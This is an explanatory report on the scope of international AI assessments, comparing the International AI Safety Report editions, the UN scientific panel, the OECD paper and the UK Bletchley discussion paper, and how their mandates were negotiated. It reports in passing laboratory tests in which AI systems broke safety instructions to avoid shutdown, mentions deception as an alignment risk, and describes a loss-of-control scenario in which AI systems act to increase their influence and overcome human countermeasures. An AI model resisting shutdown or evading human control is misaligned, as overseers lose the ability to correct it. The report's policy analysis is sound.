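# What international AI assessments should cover: catastrophic risk, present harms and benefits

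## What international AI assessments are and what their scope means

International AI assessments are reports in which appointed experts gather and weigh existing evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, without recommending policies. These reports differ in the subjects they cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave bias and environmental damage a chapter each. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published thirteen months later, dropped both chapters. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, covered both subjects.

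Neither problem had gone away in the meantime, and the UN experts describe the environmental impacts as growing significantly. The assessments differed in scope, meaning what each one covers. Governments, scientists and campaigners disagree about how broad the scope should be, and they can easily misunderstand each other because the word refers to several separate choices.

### What an assessment does

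Assessment writers read other people's studies, judge how far to trust them, and record where experts agree, where they disagree, and which questions remain unanswered. They mostly run no experiments for the assessment. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, calls for a yearly summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio and colleagues work under a similar rule and make no specific policy recommendations.

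An assessment creates no duties for anyone, unlike a treaty, which binds the governments that negotiate and sign it. The UN scientific panel states in a disclaimer that its publication does not change any member state's position on any multilateral agreement. A regulation has legal force within one jurisdiction. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents.

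Assessments also differ from the safety reports that AI laboratories publish about their own products. These reports are usually model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features. The developer picks the tests and decides what to disclose. Assessment writers work outside the companies but are not entirely independent of them. The UN panel observes that government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts of the 2026 Safety Report.

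### The reports and the bodies behind them

The earliest of the main documents is *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper the UK government wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Because a single government produced it, it counts as a forerunner of the international assessments. Its opening pages state that it does not represent government policy.

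The International AI Safety Report began at that summit, where the countries present agreed to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

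The UN scientific panel is newer and more formally established. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two share a nationality or an employer. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its July 2026 report is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

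The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, publishes papers on AI but has no single flagship assessment. Its paper most relevant to scope is *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which draws on an expert group and sets out ten priority benefits and ten priority risks. The paper also lists policy priorities, so it goes beyond assessment in the strict sense.

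### The basic terms

General-purpose AI means models and systems, such as ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio distinguishes the model, which is the mathematical core, from the system that a developer builds around it. GPT-4, for example, was a model, and the ChatGPT app was a system. A model still counts as general-purpose after someone adapts it to a narrower job. So does any system that runs on a general-purpose model, such as a legal-research assistant built on a chatbot model.

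Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, gives a similar definition. Anthropic's Mythos model fitted it in April 2026. The UN scientific panel reports that testers used advanced models of this type to find software flaws that had survived for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The models that qualify as frontier AI change over time. The 2025 Safety Report listed GPT-4o among its examples of the most advanced systems, but GPT-4o would not make such a list now.

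Task-specific AI, or narrow AI, does one task or a few closely related ones, such as checking images of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The UN panel reports that this screening has reached more than 600,000 people in India, and that it saved patients from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them.

The border between general-purpose and task-specific AI is less firm than the definitions suggest. In 2023 the UK government classed the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as narrow AI, which its discussion paper did not cover. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues classed DALL·E 3 as general-purpose. They did the same for AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, like predicting how proteins interact. A rule that limits an assessment to general-purpose AI can therefore include or exclude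 a system depending on who applies it.

The words for harm need the same care:

- Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the loss of human control over AI. One example is an AI model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind.
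- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, and people would find control hard or impossible to regain. In 2023 the authors of the UK government's discussion paper reasoned that this would become catastrophic only if AI systems had some control over things like military or financial systems, and they described the risk as "hypothetical and hotly disputed". By July 2026 the UN panel could point to laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
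- Present harms are harms that people have already documented, among them discrimination, privacy violations, sexual deepfakes and the exploitation of workers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025.
- Systemic risks, in the Safety Report's usage, come from widespread use of AI across society, with effects on jobs as the standard example. The EU's AI Act attaches the same phrase to something else, namely the risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A reader who moves between the two documents has to switch definitions.

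These categories overlap. The 2026 Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but these include present harms. Its first risk chapter covers scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, all of which are already happening. Dropping bias while keeping deepfakes is therefore not simply a choice to cover future risks instead of present harms.

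### Five choices inside one word

Scope means which systems the experts examine, which harms they include, whether they count benefits, which domains they exclude and how far ahead they look.

The choice of AI systems affects which benefits and harms an assessment covers. The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of the day, on the ground that this kind of AI had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks least. The UN panel also focused on general-purpose AI but included task-specific systems, which accounted for many of the best-supported benefits it found, in areas such as disease screening and crop forecasting. An assessment that excludes task-specific systems leaves out much of the evidence for AI's benefits, as well as harms such as those from biased hiring software.

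A report can start from a broad definition of AI safety and still cover a narrow range of harms. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. But it focused the summit on misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes and national governments. The 2026 Safety Report is broader than the summit's agenda, with chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, but narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered privacy and copyright.

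The 2025 Safety Report calls the benefits of general-purpose AI vast but leaves them outside its scope, adding that policymakers need to consider both benefits and risks. The UN resolution asks for "opportunities, risks and impacts", so the UN panel has to cover benefits whether or not its members would have chosen to.

Military uses are the main excluded domain. The UN General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters, which rules out autonomous weapons. The panel's members concluded that they also had to leave out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it involves the military domain, though they still discuss what private individuals or groups might do with them. The 2025 Safety Report leaves out military uses of narrow AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons, which it says other forums cover.

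The further ahead an assessment looks, the less evidence it has and the more it has to rely on forecasts. Bengio and colleagues look as far as 2030, using four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation in AI capabilities to accelerating improvement. The UN panel sketches short-, medium- and long-term paths, mostly without dates. Both groups call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The 2026 Safety Report focuses on emerging risks because scientific understanding is thinnest there, and it cites the dilemma as a reason for this focus.

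### Where the boundary comes from

Governments decide only part of what an assessment covers through its mandate, the text or decision that commissions the assessment and sets its limits. A mandate can exclude a subject entirely, as the UN resolution does with military AI. But although the two full editions of the Safety Report have the same Bletchley mandate, they differ on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, so something other than the mandate must have caused those differences.

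The chair and the writing team chose the scope of the 2026 edition, since they had full discretion over the content. The 2025 edition had left the scope of future reports open. In the 2026 foreword, Bengio writes that the team narrowed it "following extensive consultation", because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and because a narrower report would complement other work, including the UN panel's. The UN panel's members had a broad mandate but also chose to concentrate on what they considered some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

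These decisions then shape the chapter list. A subject with its own chapter gets named authors, a summary of the evidence and a list of gaps, while other subjects may still come up in passing. The 2025 report, for instance, used evidence about narrow AI throughout but excluded narrow AI's risks, so a minister's adviser would not have found a balanced account of those risks there.

Rules about evidence also affect an assessment's scope, though less visibly. The 2025 team considered studies published before 5 December 2024. In the weeks between that date and publication, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note explaining that AI had gained capabilities since the team finished writing. The team's criteria for a high-quality source included a clear account of methods and limitations, which is uncontroversial, and influence in the scientific community,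 which probably favours questions that many researchers already study.

Some evidence is missing before any such rule applies. The same authors found biological and chemical risks hard to assess comprehensively because much of the relevant research is classified. The UN scientific panel found that studies of AI's impacts come disproportionately from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies lean toward large firms and formal employment. An assessment with a worldwide mandate can therefore still describe mainly the richer part of the world.

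### Why scope matters, and who wants what

International AI assessments exist to give governments a common set of facts. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. If a subject is missing from the baseline, negotiators have no agreed account of it to cite, and anyone who raises it must first establish the facts. This probably matters most to countries without experts of their own. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

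Leaving a subject out of one assessment weakens its place in the shared evidence but does not remove it from policy. Discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions whether or not an assessment has a chapter on bias, and a government that wants evidence on data centres' water use can commission it. One assessment can also draw on another's findings, as the UN panel does when it cites the 2026 Safety Report.

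The main positions on what the scope should be are these:

- Assessments should concentrate on frontier systems and severe risks, where the uncertainty is greatest and mistakes could cost the most.
- Assessments should start from the harms that people already suffer, from task-specific systems as much as from chatbots.
- Assessments should weigh benefits beside risks, because a government cannot judge what a restriction costs if it sees only the dangers.
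- Assessments should serve innovation and national security, an emphasis that has gained ground among governments since 2025.
- Several assessments should divide the subjects between them, as Bengio and colleagues intend with the UN panel.

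## How the mandates were written, from Bletchley in 2023 to the United Nations in 2025

British officials drafted the mandate for the International AI Safety Report in the autumn of 2023, while they prepared the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Diplomats in New York negotiated a broad mandate for the UN scientific panel between January and August 2025. The British mandate was narrowly worded, but the first full report produced under it covered far more than the wording suggests, because the mandate limited the kind of AI and left the choice of harms largely to the chair.

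### The agenda for the summit

Before the summit, the UK government published an introduction explaining its two focuses, misuse and loss of control. Officials thought these were the harms most likely to arise at the frontier. They argued that the capabilities of new models were very hard to predict, sometimes even for their developers, and that models many times more powerful might arrive soon.

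For bias, misinformation and mass automation, the officials pointed to work already under way elsewhere. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, were studying AI policy. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 countries were discussing advanced AI in the Hiroshima process. Each government could also act at home, as the UK was doing with a white paper on regulation. The officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise these harms and that the summit should complement existing efforts.

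So the UK's case rested on a division of labour, which works only if the countries concerned have a place in the other forums. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank counted nine countries at the summit, including Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership. A Kenyan minister who cared most about biased lending software, for example, would have been referred to bodies in which Kenya had no seat.

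The summit was limited to frontier AI, but from the start it could also discuss narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, because officials admitted that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be.

The UK government and partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute held about two dozen events in the weeks before the summit. According to the government's summary, participants broadly agreed with the choice of frontier risks. They also raised deepfakes, disinformation, online fraud, job losses, discrimination and autonomous weapons, and pointed out that some of these harms come from applying AI to already harmful practices and do not require frontier technology.

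"Broadly agreed" is weak evidence of support, because government officials wrote the summary and warned that an entry might reflect a single participant's view. The participants' comments on evidence are more useful here. They wanted a clearer picture of the risks of AI, and the summary recommended a synthesis of the research available worldwide, which it said the UK would be well placed to lead. The recommendation did not limit the synthesis to frontier AI.

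Civil society groups were blunter, protesting against the agenda in an open letter that October. Most of those who came to London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley, so they met separately at the British Library. Frank, writing for CSIS, called the focus on frontier AI the greatest point of contention during and after the event. Some campaigners believed that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a milder version of the complaint in a speech at the American embassy, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly patient to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

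### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published on 1 November. Much of the text is about AI in general. The signatories began with the benefits AI could bring to health, education, food security and climate. They noted that AI is already used in housing, employment and the courts, and they called fairness, privacy and reducing bias "critically important" and urgent.

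The signatories then described "particular safety risks" from frontier AI and its potential for catastrophic harm. Their agenda for joint work covers only these frontier risks, and commits them to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies for managing them. For everything else, they welcomed efforts in existing forums. In the later argument over scope, supporters of a narrow assessment can therefore cite the agenda, while supporters of a broad one can cite the clause that places it within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies".

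The closed-door discussions were less uniform. The UK published the chairs' notes from the first day's roundtables as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). At the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. Another group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, discussed what happens as society adopts frontier AI and concluded that known systems already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

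Schaake's group was talking about frontier AI too. Chatbots and image generators can discriminate and spread falsehoods as well as help someone make a weapon, so limiting an assessment to frontier systems does not determine which of their harms it should include, and the summit did not settle that question.

The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government wrote as host, records in diplomatic language that participants had "a range of views" on which risks should come first. They found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Many wanted to tackle both at once, and participants asked for the same energy and urgency on current harms as on frontier risks. These passages do not identify the governments that wanted a wider agenda.

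Every country at the Bletchley summit welcomed the plan for a scientific report, which the UK government announced on 2 November in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Yoshua Bengio would chair the report, advised by a panel of experts from the participating countries. The statement gave the report a "narrowly defined scope", covering the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models. The UK expected it to complement the work of the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to inform the UN's advisory body on AI.

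The commission left out benefits and mentioned only capabilities and risks, although the Bletchley Declaration opens with benefits and "AI for good" was one of the summit's five objectives. An author could describe what a model can do for a doctor as a capability, but was not asked to estimate how much patients gain.

### How a report on frontier AI came to cover bias and copyright

The commission did not define which risks counted. In February 2024 the UK government published procedures for the report under the title *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and these did the most to widen the report's scope. Under these procedures, the chair had the final decision on scope, the writing team and the wording. The authors had to consider socio-economic as well as technical evidence, and aim to cover all the capabilities and risks of the AI systems in scope.

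Under that rule, the chair decides which AI systems the report covers, and the authors then have to cover the risks of those systems comprehensively. Chatbots have documented biases, and companies train them on copyrighted books and personal data. Once large language models were in scope, leaving these problems out would have been hard to justify under the rule.

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), already had sections on all of them, as well as on jobs, the environment and the global divide in AI development. It mostly replaced the summit's word "frontier" with "general-purpose", though it still concentrated on the most advanced systems. It classed both bias and loss of control as risks from malfunctions, because in both cases an AI system causes harm that nobody intended.

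Governments influenced the scope through their nominees. The procedures set up an Expert Advisory Panel to advise the chair, with one member nominated by each country at the summit and one by the UN. In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for commenting on the full draft. The panel could not overrule the chair, but a member who still disagreed at the end could have the objection printed.

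Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, put a dissent on record. He found the tone of the interim report excessively negative and feared that policymakers would discount it. He also asked that later editions cover the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Since no other member recorded a dissent, the long list of risks was probably not controversial among the nominees, though members may have settled other disputes in meetings.

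Bengio also wanted more breadth. In a closing note to the interim report, he wrote that covering the risks comprehensively had been a top priority, but that the team had too little time to treat every issue in depth. The next edition would include more on the environment and on the divide between countries that can build AI and those that cannot. He also warned of a trade-off between breadth and depth, and two years later the team cited the value of careful analysis when it shortened the list of subjects.

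Outside reviewers pushed in the same direction before the full report was published in January 2025. Bengio credits reviewers from industry and civil society with making it more comprehensive. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work on the social effects of technology, and several leading AI developers. The published record shows who influenced the scope, but not who proposed any particular chapter.

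In the meantime, the restriction to general-purpose AI became a settled feature of the series, so the harms of task-specific systems stayed outside its scope. The interim report explained the restriction partly by the short time available for writing, and added that narrow AI can also pose significant risks. The full report no longer mentioned time but kept the other reasons, the speed of progress and the poor understanding of the risks. Bengio had already written in 2024 that the restriction was the right decision.

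### From the UN advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

The UN began working toward an assessment at about the same time as Britain. In October 2023 Secretary-General Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Bletchley report was supposed to inform. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and recommended an international scientific panel that would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. The UN names these recommendations as one of two foundations of the panel it has since created.

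The other is the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Diplomats had been working on the panel well before the advisory body finished. An early draft already called for a panel to carry out "scientific risk and evidence-based opportunity assessments", according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital negotiations.

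In the final Compact, governments asked for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The addition of "impact" lets a panel study an effect without first judging it good or bad, which calling it a risk or an opportunity would require. This matters because many effects of AI, such as a shift of work from one occupation to another, are good for some people and bad for others.

UN member states treated AI largely as a question of development, whereas UK officials had asked which risks needed a new international conversation. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the first negotiating paper for the panel, opens with AI's potential to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and education. With that focus on development, an assessment that left out benefits would have made little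 sense.

### The negotiation of resolution 79/325

The Compact provided for a panel but did not specify how it would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. They consulted member states in January and February 2025 and published the elements paper on 28 February. Their first full draft followed on 19 March (CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025). The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) answered the draft paragraph by paragraph, and organisations that had followed the Compact talks sent comments in a joint letter (Article 19, *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation*, 2025).

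The task of the panel shrank as the drafts went on:

| Text | What the panel should assess | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper of the United Nations, February 2025 | opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks | horizon scanning, early warnings, new research on gaps in countries' capacity |
| First draft, March 2025, as ICC quotes it | opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | identifying capacity gaps and model biases |
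| Second revision in the UN General Assembly, June 2025 | opportunities, risks and impacts | thematic briefs |
| Final resolution of the UN General Assembly, August 2025 | opportunities, risks and impacts | thematic briefs |

The main change to the mandate came in the second revision, which negotiators released on 4 June. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that this draft gave fewer details than earlier versions. The revision removed capabilities, model biases and early warnings from the mandate, and introduced the limit to existing research and the rule against prescribing policy.

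The panel can still cover subjects whose names were dropped from the list. Its July 2026 report covers bias, which falls under "impacts", and describes what frontier models can do, which is necessary to explain the risks of AI. The mandate excludes military uses but does not otherwise restrict "artificial intelligence", so it also covers task-specific systems.

The limit to existing research probably has more effect. The elements paper would have had the panel start its own research on capacity gaps, which mainly concern poorer countries. The final text allows the panel to report that studies from those countries are scarce, but gives it no mandate to produce them. The final text also weakened early warnings, because a yearly summary is slow for a field in which new models appear every few months, and the briefs that the panel may publish in between get less scientific scrutiny than the main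 report.

The drafts carry no names, so they show when a phrase changed but not which state changed it. The best public account of who wanted what comes from Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Oweke described the talks in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In this account the contentious point was how far governments should be able to influence the panel:

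- Developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance. They also wanted a bigger part in nominating its experts.
- The countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.
- Both groups wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. Industry pays for much AI research, which Oweke says tilts the field toward commercial applications and away from the effects on society.
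- Governments also wanted to keep UN agencies out of the substance, because the agencies compete with each other for mandates and money.

Oweke negotiated for one side, and the adverb suggests sympathy with it, but successive drafts fit the account. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the May plan, under which a committee of 20 would appoint the experts. Member states would nominate half of the committee, and a "Plenary on AI" would elect that half. By June the plenary had been dropped, and the Secretary-General was to recommend the experts, giving due consideration to governments' nominations. The July version in the UN General Assembly deleted the reference to due consideration, and the final text of August restored it.

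Developing countries seem to have made other gains too. From the third revision onward, the UN General Assembly drafts require balanced geographic representation on the panel, and its co-chairs are to hear governments' views up to twice a year instead of once. In July negotiators added that selection should take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. These changes affect who interprets the formula on opportunities, risks and impacts, though not the formula itself. A panel with members from Lagos and Manila is more likely to ask, for example, whether a hospital can use AI at all.

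### Who decides what the UN panel covers

Arguments over control of the panel were partly about scope. In older UN scientific bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments have a formal role in defining the questions, reviewing the drafts and approving the summaries for policymakers, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A plenary of all member states sets each body's rules of procedure.

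Some outsiders thought an AI panel needed more political involvement because its subject was so broad. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, expected the panel to deal with issues beyond the scope of any traditional scientific panel. It proposed an advisory council that could revise the wording of reports by a two-thirds majority, to encourage governments to accept the results. The reasoning is plausible, since a report on jobs, culture and human rights touches more national interests than a report on model testing. But that majority could also soften a finding that the evidence supports. Oweke notes that the politics of climate change have made the IPCC's approval procedures increasingly difficult.

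Diplomats adopted neither the council nor a plenary. The final resolution also omits the elements paper's suggestion that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting at which the panel presents its report, could propose subjects for assessment. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The wording on scope is therefore probably short partly because governments could not agree on how to steer the panel.

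The vague wording leaves most of the choice of subjects to the 40 experts. They can give a chapter to data centres or deepfakes without asking any government, much as Bengio's team can. But if a government complains that they left something out, they have no agreed list of subjects to point to. Companies could still influence the choice through experts they employ. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 have their main job at large US technology firms. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but does not bar candidates who have them.

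The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, so there is no roll call of governments' positions. The United States voiced its opposition to the panel only later. Member states may reconsider the panel's terms of reference when they review the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

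## What each assessment covers, compared side by side

The mandates left most of the choice of subjects to the authors, so each document's chapter list is the best record of what they chose. The five documents compared here are the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023, the OECD's paper of November 2024, the Safety Reports of January 2025 and February 2026, and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. All five cover misuse, loss of control and jobs in some form. Only the OECD paper and the UN report assess benefits. The 2025 Safety Report is the only one with a chapter on copyright, and none of the five has a chapter on military use.

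The table shows whether a subject has its own place in an assessment, such as a chapter, section or list entry. Subjects without their own place may still come up elsewhere. The OECD column refers to the paper's lists of ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The UN panel calls the seven parts of its detailed findings "domains".

| | UK government, October 2023 | OECD, November 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN scientific panel, July 2026 |
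|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | frontier AI | all AI, mainly its future effects | general-purpose AI | general-purpose AI | mainly general-purpose AI, some task-specific AI |
| Misuse | section | two risks: cyberattacks, manipulation | four chapters | four chapters | parts of two domains |
| Loss of control | section | part of the risk of misaligned objectives | chapter | chapter | part of the security domain |
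| Bias | section | example under misaligned objectives | chapter | no chapter | part of the human rights domain |
| Jobs | section | a benefit and a policy priority | chapter | chapter | part of the economic domain |
| Environment | none | a benefit (climate action) | chapter | no chapter | part of the security domain |
| Privacy | passing mentions | risk | chapter | no chapter | part of the human rights domain |
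| Copyright | none | none | chapter | no chapter | passing mentions |
| Market concentration | factor that worsens other risks | risk and policy priority | chapter | no chapter | section |
| Human rights | none | part of a policy priority | no chapter | left to other assessments | domain |
| Benefits | introduction | ten benefits | outside the scope | brief mention | domain |
| Military use | none | none | no chapter | no chapter | outside the mandate |

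### General-purpose and task-specific systems

UK government officials excluded narrow systems from the scope of their paper but discussed them in the section on misuse. They wrote that narrow design tools can already help to engineer biological agents, and that a general-purpose model can instruct these tools and make them accessible to more people. Because the danger comes from combining the two, an assessment that looked only at general-purpose models would miss part of it.

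A diagram in the same paper shows that the Bletchley summit also excluded general-purpose models below the frontier. For some harms, later evidence makes that exclusion hard to defend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research in which people retrained small open models until they were as persuasive as frontier models. Offenders can also adapt open models to produce images of child abuse. Both editions of the Safety Report have a chapter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

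The OECD paper covers every kind of AI, but it was meant to focus on the medium to long term. *AI's potential futures*, a summary on the OECD's website, mentions online recommendations, facial recognition and software that screens CVs alongside AlphaFold. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) sets out the task of the group behind the paper, which is to study benefits and risks in the medium to long term. In June 2024 the members generally agreed to leave the present and the very near term to other OECD groups. The paper did not keep to this division, since the summary describes all ten risks as present today, and examples such as phishing and biased hiring are familiar problems.

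The UN panel mainly covers general-purpose AI, but much of its best evidence of benefits comes from task-specific tools, while most of the harms its members describe come from chatbots, image generators and AI agents. A minister who weighs these benefits against these risks is partly comparing different technologies. For example, the success of an eye-screening tool in Indian clinics is weak evidence about whether people should ask a chatbot about their symptoms, although by one estimate a quarter of chatbot conversations concern health or wellness.

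### Misuse and loss of control

Coverage of misuse has changed least since 2023. The UK officials discussed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Both Safety Reports have chapters on these three subjects and a fourth on harm from AI-generated content, such as scams and sexual deepfakes. The UN panel discusses attacks under security, and it discusses persuasion and election deepfakes under human rights. It cannot yet draw confident conclusions about private groups that might use AI to make biological weapons. Studies suggest that AI lowers the expertise required, but nobody knows by how much.

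The OECD's ten risks include cyberattacks and manipulation but not biological or chemical weapons, which both editions of the Safety Report cover in a full chapter. An adviser who worked from the OECD's list would overlook that danger.

On loss of control, the UK officials described two ways in which it could happen:

- People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or more effective, until taking them back became too costly or risky.
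- AI systems might act to increase their own influence. For this they would need both a tendency to do so and enough ability to overcome human countermeasures.

The UN panel links the danger mainly to AI agents, which can plan and act with little human oversight. It reports that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

Several of these assessments put bias and loss of control in the same technical category, although the two usually stand for opposite sides in debates about scope. The UK officials wrote that discrimination can be an alignment problem, meaning that the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The OECD's entry on misaligned objectives ranges from hiring software that repeats past discrimination to possible catastrophe. The UN panel lists bias alongside deception and loss of control as alignment risks. Bengio's 2025 report classed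 both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, but the malfunctions section of the 2026 edition drops bias and covers only reliability and loss of control.

### Jobs, the environment and other effects on society

All five documents mention jobs, but they treat them differently. The UK officials classed labour market disruption as a societal harm and mentioned better working conditions as a possible benefit. The OECD's experts listed better jobs as a benefit and retraining as a policy priority. Their ten risks do not include job losses, and the closest is growing inequality. The UN panel covers employment as part of a wider domain on the economy, where its main open question is who will receive the gains.

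The space given to each topic varies most for the environment. Going by page numbers, the longest risk chapter in the 2025 Safety Report was on the environment, at eleven pages, one more than loss of control. The UN panel covers all seven of its domains in about 18 pages. It makes one key point about the environment, in a domain mostly about security, and briefly returns to the topic as a gap in the evidence. The OECD's experts listed AI as a way to fight climate change, but their ten risks do not include AI's energy and water use. The UK paper has no section on the environment.

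All five documents except the 2026 Safety Report treat market concentration as a separate subject. The UK officials explained that concentration could reinforce itself because training costs keep small firms out and a leading company can use its customers' data to improve its next model. They counted concentration as a factor that worsens other risks. The OECD's experts went further, warning that control over key AI systems could turn into political power. Members of the UN panel reported that one company holds at least 80% of the world market at some steps in the AI chip supply chain, as Nvidia does in chip design.

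Outside the Safety Report, the OECD and the UN panel both address privacy by covering surveillance. The UN panel mentions copyright only twice in its findings. It names legal clarity about copyrighted training data as a condition for attracting investment, and it asks how copyright law will adapt to AI. Neither passage assesses the harm to writers or artists.

Only the UN panel has a domain on human rights, which affects where particular harms appear. Bengio and colleagues discuss sexual deepfakes as malicious use, while the panel discusses them under children's right to protection from sexual exploitation and cites an estimate that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. The panel also covers subjects that have no chapter or section in any of the other four documents, including AI companions, users' mental health, and the thousands of languages that current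 models serve badly.

### Benefits and how the OECD made its lists

The OECD's expert group had grown to more than 65 members by June 2024. Its co-chairs were Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. Members first described futures they wanted and futures they wanted to avoid. The OECD then surveyed them about possible benefits, risks and solutions, and they discussed early results in September 2023, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024).

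Research, discussion and the survey produced 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, as OECD (2024) reports in its summary of the June meeting. The group cut each list to ten and compared the results with what governments were already doing. In shortened form, the lists are:

- **Benefits:** faster scientific progress; economic growth; less poverty and inequality; progress on global problems such as climate change; better decisions and forecasts; better information; better health care and education; better jobs; stronger citizens and civil society; more transparent and accountable institutions.
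- **Risks:** sophisticated cyberattacks; manipulation and disinformation; races between companies or countries at the expense of safety; misaligned objectives; concentration of power; failures in critical systems; surveillance and loss of privacy; governments unable to keep up; opaque systems for which nobody answers; greater inequality.
- **Policy priorities:** clear rules on liability; bans on harmful uses; disclosure by developers; risk management; measures against races; investment in safety research; preparing workers; support for civil society; limits on the concentration of power; policies aimed at particular benefits.

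These lists record what a large group of experts thought most important, not how strong the evidence was. At the June meeting one member proposed giving priority to the risks with the best empirical support, and another wanted to survey more academics and civil society experts. Both proposals suggest that some members wanted more of this in the first round. In an exercise it called experimental, the OECD also commissioned forecasts of the probability of various benefits and risks, to compare the experts with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction.

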